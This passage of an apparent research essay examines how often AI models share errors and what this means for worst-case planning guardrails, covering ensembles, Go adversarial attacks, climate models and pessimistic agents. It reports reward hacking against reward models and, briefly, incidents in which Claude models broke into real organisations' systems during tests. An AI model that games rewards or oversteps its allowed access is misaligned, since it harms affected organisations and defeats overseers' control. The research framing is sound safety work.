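Chen (2026) measured how often every model in a pool fails the same problem, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* The pool had 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2 per cent). The best single model failed about 16 per cent, so roughly two thirds of the problems it missed were solved by at least one other model.

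Calculations from the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all 67 would fail together on only about 2 per cent of the problems. This underestimate grew with the size of the pool, from nothing for two models to a factor of about 2.5 for 67. Error rates and pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models in a pool are wrong together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair is uncorrelated. If the models are fully independent, all three are wrong together an eighth of the time. But the error rates and pairwise correlations are the same if only four patterns can occur, each equally often: all three are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. In that case, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time.

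Chen attributes the gap to problems that every model fails, since adding models can't push the rate of total failure below the share of such problems. The earlier calculations about search assumed normally distributed errors, equally correlated between every pair of models, and under that assumption a large enough set covers every plan. If Chen's explanation also holds for world models, those figures are too optimistic for large sets. But the evidence is thin. There were only 17 total failures, so the 95 per cent interval for the rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a problem that no model can solve.

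The format of the questions also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen gave the models 79 graduate-level science questions, with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, there were 10 questions that every model got wrong. The options always include the right answer, and in a large pool some weak model will probably guess it. A planner's models have no such list to choose from, so multiple-choice tests probably make total failure look rarer than it would be in planning.

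Other studies report an *effective number* of models, meaning the number of independent models whose average would be equally reliable. For K models with an average error correlation of ρ, it is K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the effective number was about 2.2. The figure for human annotators was 5.8. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an effective number of about 3.5 for ten other judge models, and *Hidden Clones* (2026), using a different method, reports fewer than three for 17 models that handle images and text.

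Effective numbers describe averages, so they don't directly measure worst-case protection. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent models would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. About 2.6 independent models with error rates of about 32 per cent would all be wrong as often as Kohli's nine were, which is slightly more than the 2.2 that the formula gives. Item difficulty, which Kohli judged by how much people disagreed, explained little of the overlap. The models shared a bias towards wrongly answering "contradiction", which accounted for half of the errors on items that all nine got wrong.

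### Errors in the same direction

Numerical estimates can indicate whether models share optimism or pessimism because they can be too high or too low, unlike wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested 15 models with downloadable weights on 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities. They had each model answer each question about 350 times and measured its average error in powers of ten.

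The average errors of two models typically had a correlation of 0.83 across questions. A few extreme quantities inflated this figure, and corrections lowered it to between 0.60 and 0.69. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at about two million, but this pattern explained only a small part of the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly having wrong answers, but removing those questions changed the results little, so bad answer keys were not the main cause either.

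If the errors of ten world models had a correlation of 0.65, the earlier calculation implies that the largest shared error among a million plans would typically be about 3.3 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 if the errors were independent. It is unclear whether world models are that similar, because the 15 models were small by current standards and estimating a quantity is a different task from predicting what a plan will do.

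Forecasting is closer to what a world model does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the correlation between the models may not come from mistakes. If three forecasters rightly give an event a 70 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, all three have the same error of 0.7. This also affects human forecasters, but the human figures come from other research, so the size of the difference between models and humans is uncertain.

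### Reward models and judges under selection

Models that rarely share errors on a fixed test may still share them on outputs selected for high scores. The best-known evidence comes from reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) combined the scores of several reward models, both to train a language model and to choose among its answers. This reduced *reward hacking*, in which the language model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. Combining scores helped more when the reward models came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. But some kinds of hacking persisted because all the reward models made similar errors.

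Disagreement between models can't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone never identify such an error. If five judges each give an answer 8 points, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5, with every judge 3 points too generous. The scores are the same in both cases, so only an outside measure of quality can tell them apart.

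They also show that random noise in the outside measure can't be distinguished from an error that all the judges share. In one of their tests, four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, but the outside measure was another learned judge, and its noise may account for part of the apparent overlap in their errors. The same caution applies to Kohli's results, because a questionable human majority would have made all nine models look wrong together.

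Another test used the known answers to mathematics problems as the outside measure. A small language model proposed 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and at least one was correct for 44 of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges found a correct one for 12 problems. Choosing the answer whose lowest score was highest, as a maximin planner would, found one for 13. A single judge, picked in advance as the best, found one for 9. Using five judges instead of one also reduced how much the winning score overstated the answer's quality. The difference between the two ways of combining the five scores could easily be chance. The test covered one task, and only 3 per cent of the language model's answers were correct, so it was too small to show whether worst-case selection has an advantage.

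### A weakness that Go programs share

A search for weaknesses in one Go program found an error that many others shared. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that learned to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then fails to defend. This "cyclic" attack worked even when KataGo used up to ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers learned to play the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat a range of other superhuman programs.

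The search against one program found a weakness that separately trained programs shared, so a panel of those programs wouldn't have caught it. The programs have a lot in common, though, since most learn by playing against themselves and combine a neural network with a search through possible moves. They also have the exact rules of Go, so their model of what each move does to the board is perfect. The shared error is in their estimates of which positions are winning. The case is therefore evidence that value estimates, which a planner also needs, can share errors, but it doesn't show that world models do.

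Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers, even though Go's simple, fixed rules should favour the defender. Most of the attacks that reliably worked were again cyclic.

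### Climate models

Climate models are world models in the sense used here, because they predict how the climate would respond to different paths of emissions. Institutes around the world build them and submit results to a common project, CMIP. In *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared how 24 of these models simulated the climate of the twentieth century, and estimated that they amounted to about eight independent models. Some of the overlap was between models from different institutes.

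Models share errors partly because institutes reuse each other's work. *ClimateSet* (2023) notes that the ACCESS-CM2 model has the same atmospheric component as the HadGEM3 models, which come from another institute. Institutes may also keep large amounts of code from one round of models to the next, according to *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020), so a new round isn't a fully independent check on the last. *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) concluded that the range of the CMIP3 predictions probably understated the real uncertainty because the models shared defects. The most pessimistic model may therefore not be pessimistic enough for a worst-case planner.

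Dependence between models can also distort probabilities. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimated the chance of more than 2 degrees of warming under a moderate emissions scenario. The estimate was 72 per cent with 13 models chosen to limit overlap, and 85 per cent with all 24 available models, which included close relatives of some of the 13. In worst-case planning, an extra copy of a model does harm only if someone treats the larger number of models as evidence of coverage.

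Climate scientists can check their models only against the past. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) represents the error that all the models share as an unknown difference between the real climate and a representative model, and reports no published alternative to this approach.

### What makes errors more or less shared

A common origin increases the overlap in errors only modestly. On the larger of the two leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers coincided about 7 percentage points more often for models from the same company and 8 points more for models with the same base architecture. Even for models with neither in common, wrong answers coincided about 40 per cent of the time, far more often than random choice would predict. In *Hidden Clones*, the correlation was 0.67 within families of models and 0.53 between them.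 Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't remove shared errors. Choosing models from different companies is therefore worthwhile, but most of the overlap remains.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary signs that using Mamba, an architecture quite different from that of most language models, may not make errors more diverse. The Go defenders' new network didn't seem to help much either.

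Shared training data are a plausible cause, because language models learn from much of the same text. But Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues compared existing models, so neither group could vary the data while holding everything else fixed. Climate research provides some indirect evidence. *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* (2020) estimated that models' results are more alike for East Asia than for central North America. One possible reason it gives is that modellers have more observations for calibrating each model in North America. If so, errors overlap most where data are scarce, and planners are least able to notice them there.

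Two studies, however, found that errors were more similar among more accurate models. Goel and colleagues developed a similarity measure that corrects for how often accurate models agree simply by being right. Two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65 per cent of questions even if their errors were unrelated. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, their agreement is 15 percentage points above chance out of a possible 35, which gives a similarity of about 0.42. Goel and colleagues calculated a version of this measure that also uses the models' stated probabilities for 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger in models that had received instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow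 requests, so training methods may contribute. Kim and colleagues also found that similarity of errors rose with accuracy.

Better models can share fewer errors overall even if they give the same wrong answer more often when both fail. For example, two weak models might both fail on 20 per cent of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, so they share an error on 10 per cent of all questions. Two better models might both fail on only 5 per cent and give the same wrong answer on 80 per cent of those, or 4 per cent of all questions. A guardrail that checks ordinary plans would benefit from the better models. A planner that searches widely may still find the remaining 4 per cent, and the better models will disagree on fewer of the questions they both get wrong.

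Models can also share an error because they all receive the same false information. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected. The incidents show that several models can receive the same wrong description of their situation, which adding another model with the same instructions wouldn't correct. They don't test worst-case planning over a set of world models, because these models weren't planning that way. They also don't give a rate of shared error, since Anthropic found the first three by searching 141,006 test runs for breaches. Nor do they show that the models shared a false belief. One recognised that its target was a real company, and another tested the connection before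 wrongly concluding that it had reached a replica of the internet. A third repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but in later experiments it usually carried on even when the evidence against this was clearer. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the misconfiguration.

### Errors on a planner's own candidates

One recent study, *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026), does measure shared error on plans that a planner's search produced. Its world models predict from images what a simulated robot's actions will lead to, for example when it pushes a block towards a target. In each situation, the planner searched through many sequences of actions and ended with a group of promising ones. Lu and colleagues ran 128 of these in the simulator, so they had both the predicted and the true result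 for each.

They then compared the models' errors on the 13 candidates that were truly best. They ignored errors that shift or rescale all of a model's predictions together, because these affect the guarantee but not the choice of plan. When models differed only in their random seeds, the correlation between their errors was between 0.72 and 1. When the models also differed in training recipe (the data and objective of their last stage of training), it was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the task. Different recipes reduced the overlap on every task, but most of the error remained common to all the models.

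Even this limited diversity helped somewhat. Lu and colleagues had the planner average the scores of three models and subtract a penalty for disagreement. On one block-pushing task, this raised the success rate from 89.6 to 92.0 per cent. Searching three times as many plans with a single model gave a rate of 89.3 per cent, so the wider search brought no benefit. In one situation, planning with any one of the three models failed, while planning with their combined score left the object 1.6 centimetres from its goal. Across tasks and recipes, combining models tended to help more when they shared less error.

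In this study, the models for a given task all started from the same released model and differed only in later training. Models from separate teams might share fewer errors. The planner also used an average with a penalty rather than the worst score. The correlations are for the plans that were truly best, but a maximin guarantee depends on how much the models all overrate the plan that the search selects. Lu and colleagues ran every candidate in the simulator, so one could calculate this shared error from the same data.

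## Building a set that is large enough

Adding models from more teams doesn't show that the set covers the plans a planner will choose. A more ambitious approach is to define the set by a rule general enough that the true world must be in it, without anyone having to think of the right model. The usual choice is the set of all worlds that a computer program could simulate. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider this set large enough that realizability, the assumption that the set contains the true world, is innocuous.

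### Every world that a program can simulate

More exactly, the set contains all *semicomputable* environments. A program can approximate such an environment's probabilities from below, getting closer the longer it runs. If the laws of nature are computable, one of these environments is our world, including any mechanisms that no scientist has thought of. The set is infinite but countable, so every member can have a positive prior weight.

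As with the harm bounds, the planner has to weight the models and ignore the least likely, because every action ends in disaster in some world in the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) mentions one possible choice of weights, the *Solomonoff prior*. It gives an environment a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text, has a weight of roughly 10^−301.

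Even a weight this small is enough for good predictions on average. The weighted mixture of all the models gives any sequence of observations at least 2^−K times the probability that the true model gives it. Suppose the true model has 1,000 bits and predicts every observation with certainty. Each time the mixture gives a probability of only 1/2 to what happens, the probability it gives to the whole sequence halves. This can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the agent runs, but any one of those times could be a catastrophe. The plausible-set guardrail would need α below 10^−301 to be sure of keeping the true model from the start.

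At Level 4 of their scale, Dalrymple and colleagues would instead ensure that the set includes the truth by proving models sound against physical laws. They argue that current theories are accurate enough to do this in many domains, and that the safety specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This would settle which laws the models must obey, but not how matter is arranged. The same laws hold whether or not a pipe has corroded, so the set would still need a model with a corroded pipe. Dalrymple and colleagues expect Level 4 to require an immense amount of computation.

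### A world that contains other planners

Other planners are especially hard to include in a set of models. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat the same game indefinitely and learn about each other by Bayes' rule. Each player's beliefs are assumed to give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is realizability applied to other agents. When it holds, the players learn to predict the game accurately, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone.

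Building a large enough set is hard because each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs, and the other players' beliefs must then include that strategy. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They start with a set of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy in the set, so two such players have a grain of truth. If the set also includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer in the set. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environment it models.

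Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 how badly learning can fail in matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues explain the argument in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). If small random amounts are added to the payoffs, a player's two options almost never have exactly equal values, so a rational player has no reason to randomise. But a player who could predict an opponent's non-random moves would exploit them. The players therefore either act irrationally or fail to learn to predict each other.

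Leike and colleagues constructed a set that avoids these problems. Its programs can query a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what any program is likely to output, including programs that query the oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then output the less likely digit. The oracle stays consistent by answering at random, so that the program outputs each digit half the time. The set contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for Bayesian agents that use the set. Wyeth and colleagues later corrected and completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

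This settles whether such a set can exist, but it doesn't help an engineer much. Programs can't compute a reflective oracle exactly. They can produce guesses that converge to one, but nobody can tell when the guesses are close. The players must also share an oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people.

A worst-case planner can avoid the problem by allowing for any behavior from other agents. In matching pennies, tossing a coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent who can't predict the toss, so the planner doesn't need to model how the opponent thinks. Self-reference is therefore a bigger obstacle to realizability than to coverage. However, allowing for any behavior makes the planner too cautious. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defects because the opponent might, so it never gains from cooperation.

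Limited computing power leads to a similar trade-off. The real world contains the planner's computer, many other computers and billions of people, so an exact simulation would need far more computation than the planner has. Any set the planner can search will therefore contain simplified models, and somebody has to show that at least one of them is pessimistic enough.

### An agent that respects precedent

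Cohen and Hutter designed an agent that combines a very large set of world models with worst-case planning. The agent ranks its models by posterior weight and keeps the most likely ones, adding them in order until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the total. It then uses maximin planning over the models it kept. Cohen and Hutter call an agent with β = 0.95 "95 per cent pessimistic".

A pessimistic agent tends to avoid trying anything new, so it also has a mentor, such as a human. At each step, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

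Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's set of world models contains the true environment and that its set of mentor models contains the mentor's policy. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Both results describe what happens in the limit and don't show how long the agent takes to approach it.

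Their main safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened. Formally, E is a set of histories that each end with an action, so an action either causes E or doesn't. Cohen and Hutter write μ for the true environment and w(μ) for its prior weight. Except when the mentor is choosing, the agent never causes E for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ))

The proof uses a second model, μ_E, which is identical to μ until E happens and then pays no reward ever again. The constant c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ. The set must contain μ_E as well as μ. The proof has four steps:

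1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E give every observation the same probability. Bayes' rule therefore changes their weights by the same factor, and the ratio stays at c_E.
2. The models that the agent ignores have less than 1 − β of the total weight. If μ_E has more than that, the agent must have kept it.
3. In μ_E, any plan whose next action causes E has a value of zero, so its worst-case value is zero too. If some other plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor.
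4. By the supermartingale argument behind the harm bounds, the chance that μ's weight ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. The weight of μ_E stays above 1 − β as long as the weight of μ stays above (1 − β)/c_E, which gives the bound.

Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, because it avoids every unprecedented event whose pessimistic copy has enough weight. This is why Cohen and Hutter present the method as protection against "unknown unknowns".

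Leike and colleagues had already used a similar model to show how a Bayesian agent can go wrong. In their version of matching pennies, the players don't know the rules, and each strongly believes that leaving its current routine would mean zero reward forever. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds and would win two thirds by always playing tails, but it never tries this, even though the true environment is in both players' sets. This player loses reward because it fears the unknown, while Cohen and Hutter use the same fear to prevent harm and rely on the mentor to limit the lost reward.

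### Numbers for the bound

The product c_E · w(μ) is the prior weight of μ_E. If w(μ) is 0.01, c_E is 0.1 and β is 0.95, the bound is 1 − 0.05/0.001, or −49, which guarantees nothing. The table shows how close β must be to 1 to bring the chance of failure down to 1 per cent.

| Prior weight of the true environment | c_E | Largest allowed value of 1 − β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
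| 0.5 | 2^−20 | about 5 in a billion |
| 2^−100 | 2^−20 | about 8 × 10^−39 |

Under the Solomonoff prior, a c_E of 2^−20 roughly means that E adds 20 bits to the program. Cohen and Hutter argue that a low w(μ) is less of a problem than it seems, because the mentor can act alone for a long time at first, and the agent can then use the resulting posterior as its prior. This could take the agent from the last row of the table to the third. It can't improve on the third row by much, because no observation made before E happens can change c_E, even if the data have identified the true environment.

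The high β required would also give the agent fewer opportunities to do better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that a 99 per cent pessimistic agent would exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and that people very often miss such patterns. This is a plausible reason to expect that agent to outperform a human mentor. But every row of the table requires a β well above 0.99, so the agent would act only on patterns it was far more certain of.

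Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody can run this agent with a large model set. Their approximate algorithm considers every possible course of events up to a horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an allowed error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only two actions, two possible rewards and nothing else to observe, there are about 10^276 courses of events. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep the safety property, but they don't prove that any does.

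### What survives when every model is wrong

Cohen and Hutter make no claim about what happens when the true environment isn't in the set. But the part of their proof that shows the agent avoids E works for the pessimistic copy of any model. One can therefore derive a version of the result that doesn't require the set to contain the true environment.

Suppose every model in a finite set is wrong, and we add a copy of each that gives zero reward after E. Each copy starts with one ninth of its original's weight. Until E happens, a copy and its original make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights can't change, and the copies together have 10 per cent of the total. If β is at least 0.9, the models that the agent keeps have more than 90 per cent of the weight, so they always include at least one copy. In that copy, any plan whose next action causes E has zero value, so the agent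 chooses a different action or defers.

In general, if every copy has at least c times its original's weight, β must be at least 1/(1 + c). For c = 0.1, this is about 0.91, compared with 0.9995 in the first row of the table. The agent is also certain to avoid causing E, rather than 99 per cent likely to avoid it. The derived condition is easier to meet because any copy will do, whereas the original proof follows only the copy of the true environment. But the argument requires at least one model to give the observations positive probability, because otherwise the posterior weights are undefined.

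This improves on the guardrail in an earlier example, which dropped its only cautious model over a small error about routine events. A guardrail can't drop a pessimistic copy for such an error while keeping the original, because the two predict routine events equally well.

The performance results no longer hold when the set contains no true model. Suppose the agent's preferred action yields 0.3 on average, but every model predicts either 0.8 or 0.9. The mentor's action yields 0.6, as every model correctly predicts. The data fit a prediction of 0.8 better than one of 0.9, but no model predicts less than 0.8, so the agent's worst-case value never falls below that. The agent therefore never defers, and it gets half the mentor's average reward forever. With other wrong models, the weights may never settle, and the agent may keep deferring forever. A maximin agent can thus be safe with respect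 to E even though all its models greatly overestimate its reward.

### How the truth returns through the event

The derived result only protects against E, so somebody still has to show that E includes the actions that lead to catastrophe. The true environment determines which actions those are, so the safety argument still depends on it even if the set of models leaves it out.

Suppose that opening a valve in a chemical plant is safe below 8 bar and causes an explosion above that. The mentor opens the valve only at 6 bar or less. Suppose also that the only copies in the set are for the event "someone opens the valve". The mentor soon opens the valve, and the plant keeps running. The copies all predicted a reward of zero, so the next reward rules them out. Nothing then stops the agent from opening the valve at 9 bar.

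Copies for the event "someone opens the valve above 7 bar" would prevent the explosion, even though 7 isn't the true limit. The set therefore needs an event that includes every catastrophic action but nothing that the mentor does. This requires much less than an exact model of the plant. But pressure has to appear in the description, and the agent has to be able to measure it. If the agent can't read a gauge, its history may be the same at 6 bar as at 9, and no event defined by histories and actions can distinguish the two pressures.

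Making E very broad doesn't solve the problem. An event such as "an action in a situation that has never occurred before" would include every new danger, but Cohen and Hutter point out that the exact same state hardly ever recurs in a complex environment, so the agent would defer almost all the time.

Their own solution is to include copies for every event that a program can check within certain limits on time and memory. This would cover pressure limits even if nobody had thought of pressure. But the check has to run at every step, so it must use little enough time and memory to keep the copy within the limits for models in the set. Checking for an open valve is easy, but predicting whether an action will lead to an economic collapse ten years later might require simulating much of the true environment.

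A different choice of E avoids the need to describe catastrophes. Cohen and Hutter consider the event that the agent does something the mentor would never do. If a program within the limits can recognise such actions, the chance that the agent ever takes one goes to zero as β approaches 1. However, "never" means with probability exactly zero, and a human may have a tiny probability of doing almost anything. The program also has to model the mentor well enough to identify the actions the mentor would never take.

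The theorem also restricts only the action that completes the event. In another of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin. Heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a reward of 1/2, so the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time. An observer is initially undecided between a fair coin and one slightly biased towards heads, and E is the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent sure of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, E would have at most about a 1 per cent chance of ever happening. Cohen and Hutter prove that when the agent also makes choices, E happens with probability 1, whatever the value of β.

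Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem still applies, so for β close to 1, the agent's own choice is unlikely to complete E. Together, the two results imply that the mentor usually completes it, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the record close to the limit. Cohen and Hutter write that a catastrophe the mentor won't cause will probably never happen. This is true only if the mentor is also safe in the situations the agent creates. A plant operator who has never caused an explosion might cause one after an agent has spent months running the plant just below its pressure limit.

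### The argument from the planner's competence

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. Recent mathematical work makes this argument more precise and partly answers the earlier objection that such a system might predict well only the steps towards its goal.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model if it performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. An observer who knows the agent's goals can recover the model from its choices. For example, the observer could let the agent choose between trying for at least k successes in 100 attempts and trying for fewer than k. The value of k at which the agent switches indicates how likely it considers success on each attempt. An agent that can pursue many different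 goals therefore can't have a model that is accurate only for one of them.

However, the theorem applies only to agents that are competent at many goals, and a system could be dangerous because it is very good at one. According to *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), which extends the result, the original theorem also assumes a finite, fully observed environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Catastrophes are usually irreversible, so the original theorem doesn't cover the kind of event that a safety guarantee is mainly meant to prevent.

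The recovered model also may not be precise enough. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the agent's goals require. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 1 per cent requires an n of about 10,000, and an error of one in a million requires about a trillion. A verifier would need something like the second figure to show that the chance of a collision is below one in a million. An agent can act perfectly without knowing how likely a harm is. A pilot who always avoids thunderstorms makes the same choices whether the risk of flying into one is 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000.

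A verifier needs an explicit world model, but the model inside a planner may not be explicit. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes how agents built on language models spread partial world models across prompts, network weights, tools and controller code, which makes these models hard to inspect or update. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, because a model of the world can be simpler than the skill of acting in it. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy for playing it well. This comparison is convincing for systems that people designed, such as games and much software. But the rules of chess describe the game completely only because people invented it, and nobody has written such rules for how a city will respond to a new kind of AI system.

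The competence argument is therefore a good reason to think accurate prediction may be possible in principle, but it doesn't show that a verifier's set of models covers the plans a planner will propose. Even a perfect copy of the planner's model would contain the planner's mistakes, so a guardrail that relied on it alone would approve the plans the planner overrates. The copy could still be worth adding to a larger set, since an extra model can lower a plan's worst-case value but never raise it.

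## Models that describe only part of the world

Each world model discussed so far gives a probability to everything the planner might observe, so someone has to model even the parts of the world that nobody understands, if only by guessing. A hypothesis can instead describe a few regularities and allow anything to happen elsewhere. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built a theory of learning and planning on this idea and called it *infra-Bayesianism*. They published it online in 2020, under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

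### Hypotheses that leave things open

In its simplest form, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set that contains every probability distribution with some property. The hypothesis is true if the real distribution has that property. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. Its set contains every distribution that makes those bits 0 with certainty, whatever probabilities it assigns to the odd bits. The odd bits could be random, or an opponent could choose them, or they could be too complex for any computer program to produce.

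A Bayesian prior can't leave the odd bits unspecified, because averaging any collection of distributions produces a single distribution, which gives each odd bit a definite probability. Kosoy describes this as a dogmatic belief that the world is computationally simple, because a Bayesian agent can only use hypotheses it can compute.

Suppose an agent may bet on each bit before it appears or pass. A correct bet wins 1 and a wrong one loses 1.

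| Hypothesis | Plan with the highest worst-case value | Guaranteed average per bit |
|---|---|---|
| Anything can happen | Never bet | 0 |
| Every even bit is 0 | Bet on 0 for even bits and pass on odd ones | 0.5 |
| Every even bit is 0, and each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6 | Bet on 0 for even bits and on 1 for odd ones | 0.6 |
| Every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1 | Bet on 0 for even bits and on 1 for odd ones | 1 |

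Each hypothesis assumes more than the one above it and guarantees at least as much. "Anything can happen" is always true, so an agent that includes it always has a true hypothesis. But this hypothesis guarantees only what the agent could get by never betting.

The agent can consider all four hypotheses and use the data to find out which are true, so it doesn't have to pick a row in advance. If the odd bits are tosses of a fair coin, the first two hypotheses are true and the other two are false, so the agent should aim for an average of 0.5.

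Worst-case planning over time requires keeping track of some extra information. Diffractor and Vanessa describe an agent that sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails" and gets a reward. The agent could be in either of two environments and has no probabilities for them. In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan that doesn't randomise is always to say "tails", which has a worst-case expected reward of 0.5.

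Now suppose the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen. Either answer might earn 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer "tails". But a plan to say "heads" after heads has a worst-case value of only 0.25. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this mistake by storing, with each distribution, the expected reward from the branches that didn't occur. Without that information, the agent might abandon its plan halfway and lose the plan's guarantee.

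### What complete models can learn anyway

The bit example makes complete models look worse than they are. *Solomonoff induction* predicts with a weighted mixture of all the models that a program can approximate. If the odd bits follow no computable rule, the true sequence isn't in this set. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) shows that the mixture's probability for the correct value of each even bit still converges to 1. The result holds for any computable pattern, but it requires rescaling the predictions so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1. Without rescaling, the mixture assigns some probability to the sequence ending, and it can fail even when each even bit repeats the odd bit before it.

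The 2011 proof relies on a result by other mathematicians, but Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) could not find a public version of it. Their paper, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, proves a bound on the errors by a different route. If a k-bit program can check the pattern, the squared errors on the predictable bits add up to at most a constant times k⁴ × 4^k. For a 20-bit program, this is more than 10^17 times the constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether a much lower bound holds in general, but they find one when the predictable bits are labels for arbitrary inputs and the labelling rule runs within a fixed time limit.

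These results cover patterns without randomness. If the even bits are 0 with probability 0.9 instead of 1, nobody knows whether ordinary Solomonoff induction always learns this pattern. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that it does for a version that can query a reflective oracle, the hypothetical device described in the previous section.

Prediction is also easier than action. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose actions don't affect what it observes, although the agent doesn't know this. Its observations repeatedly spell out a promise in Morse code that it will receive a large reward if, until a certain turn, it takes an action that lowers its immediate reward. The large reward never comes, and a new promise begins. A Bayesian agent whose only plausible explanation for the code is that the promise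 is real can keep complying for much of its life. The essay acknowledges that this requires a contrived prior, and it shows that an infra-Bayesian agent with a similar prior is misled in the same way. Partial hypotheses make it easier to state what the agent should learn, but they don't protect it from a bad prior over those hypotheses.

### A regret bound for partial models

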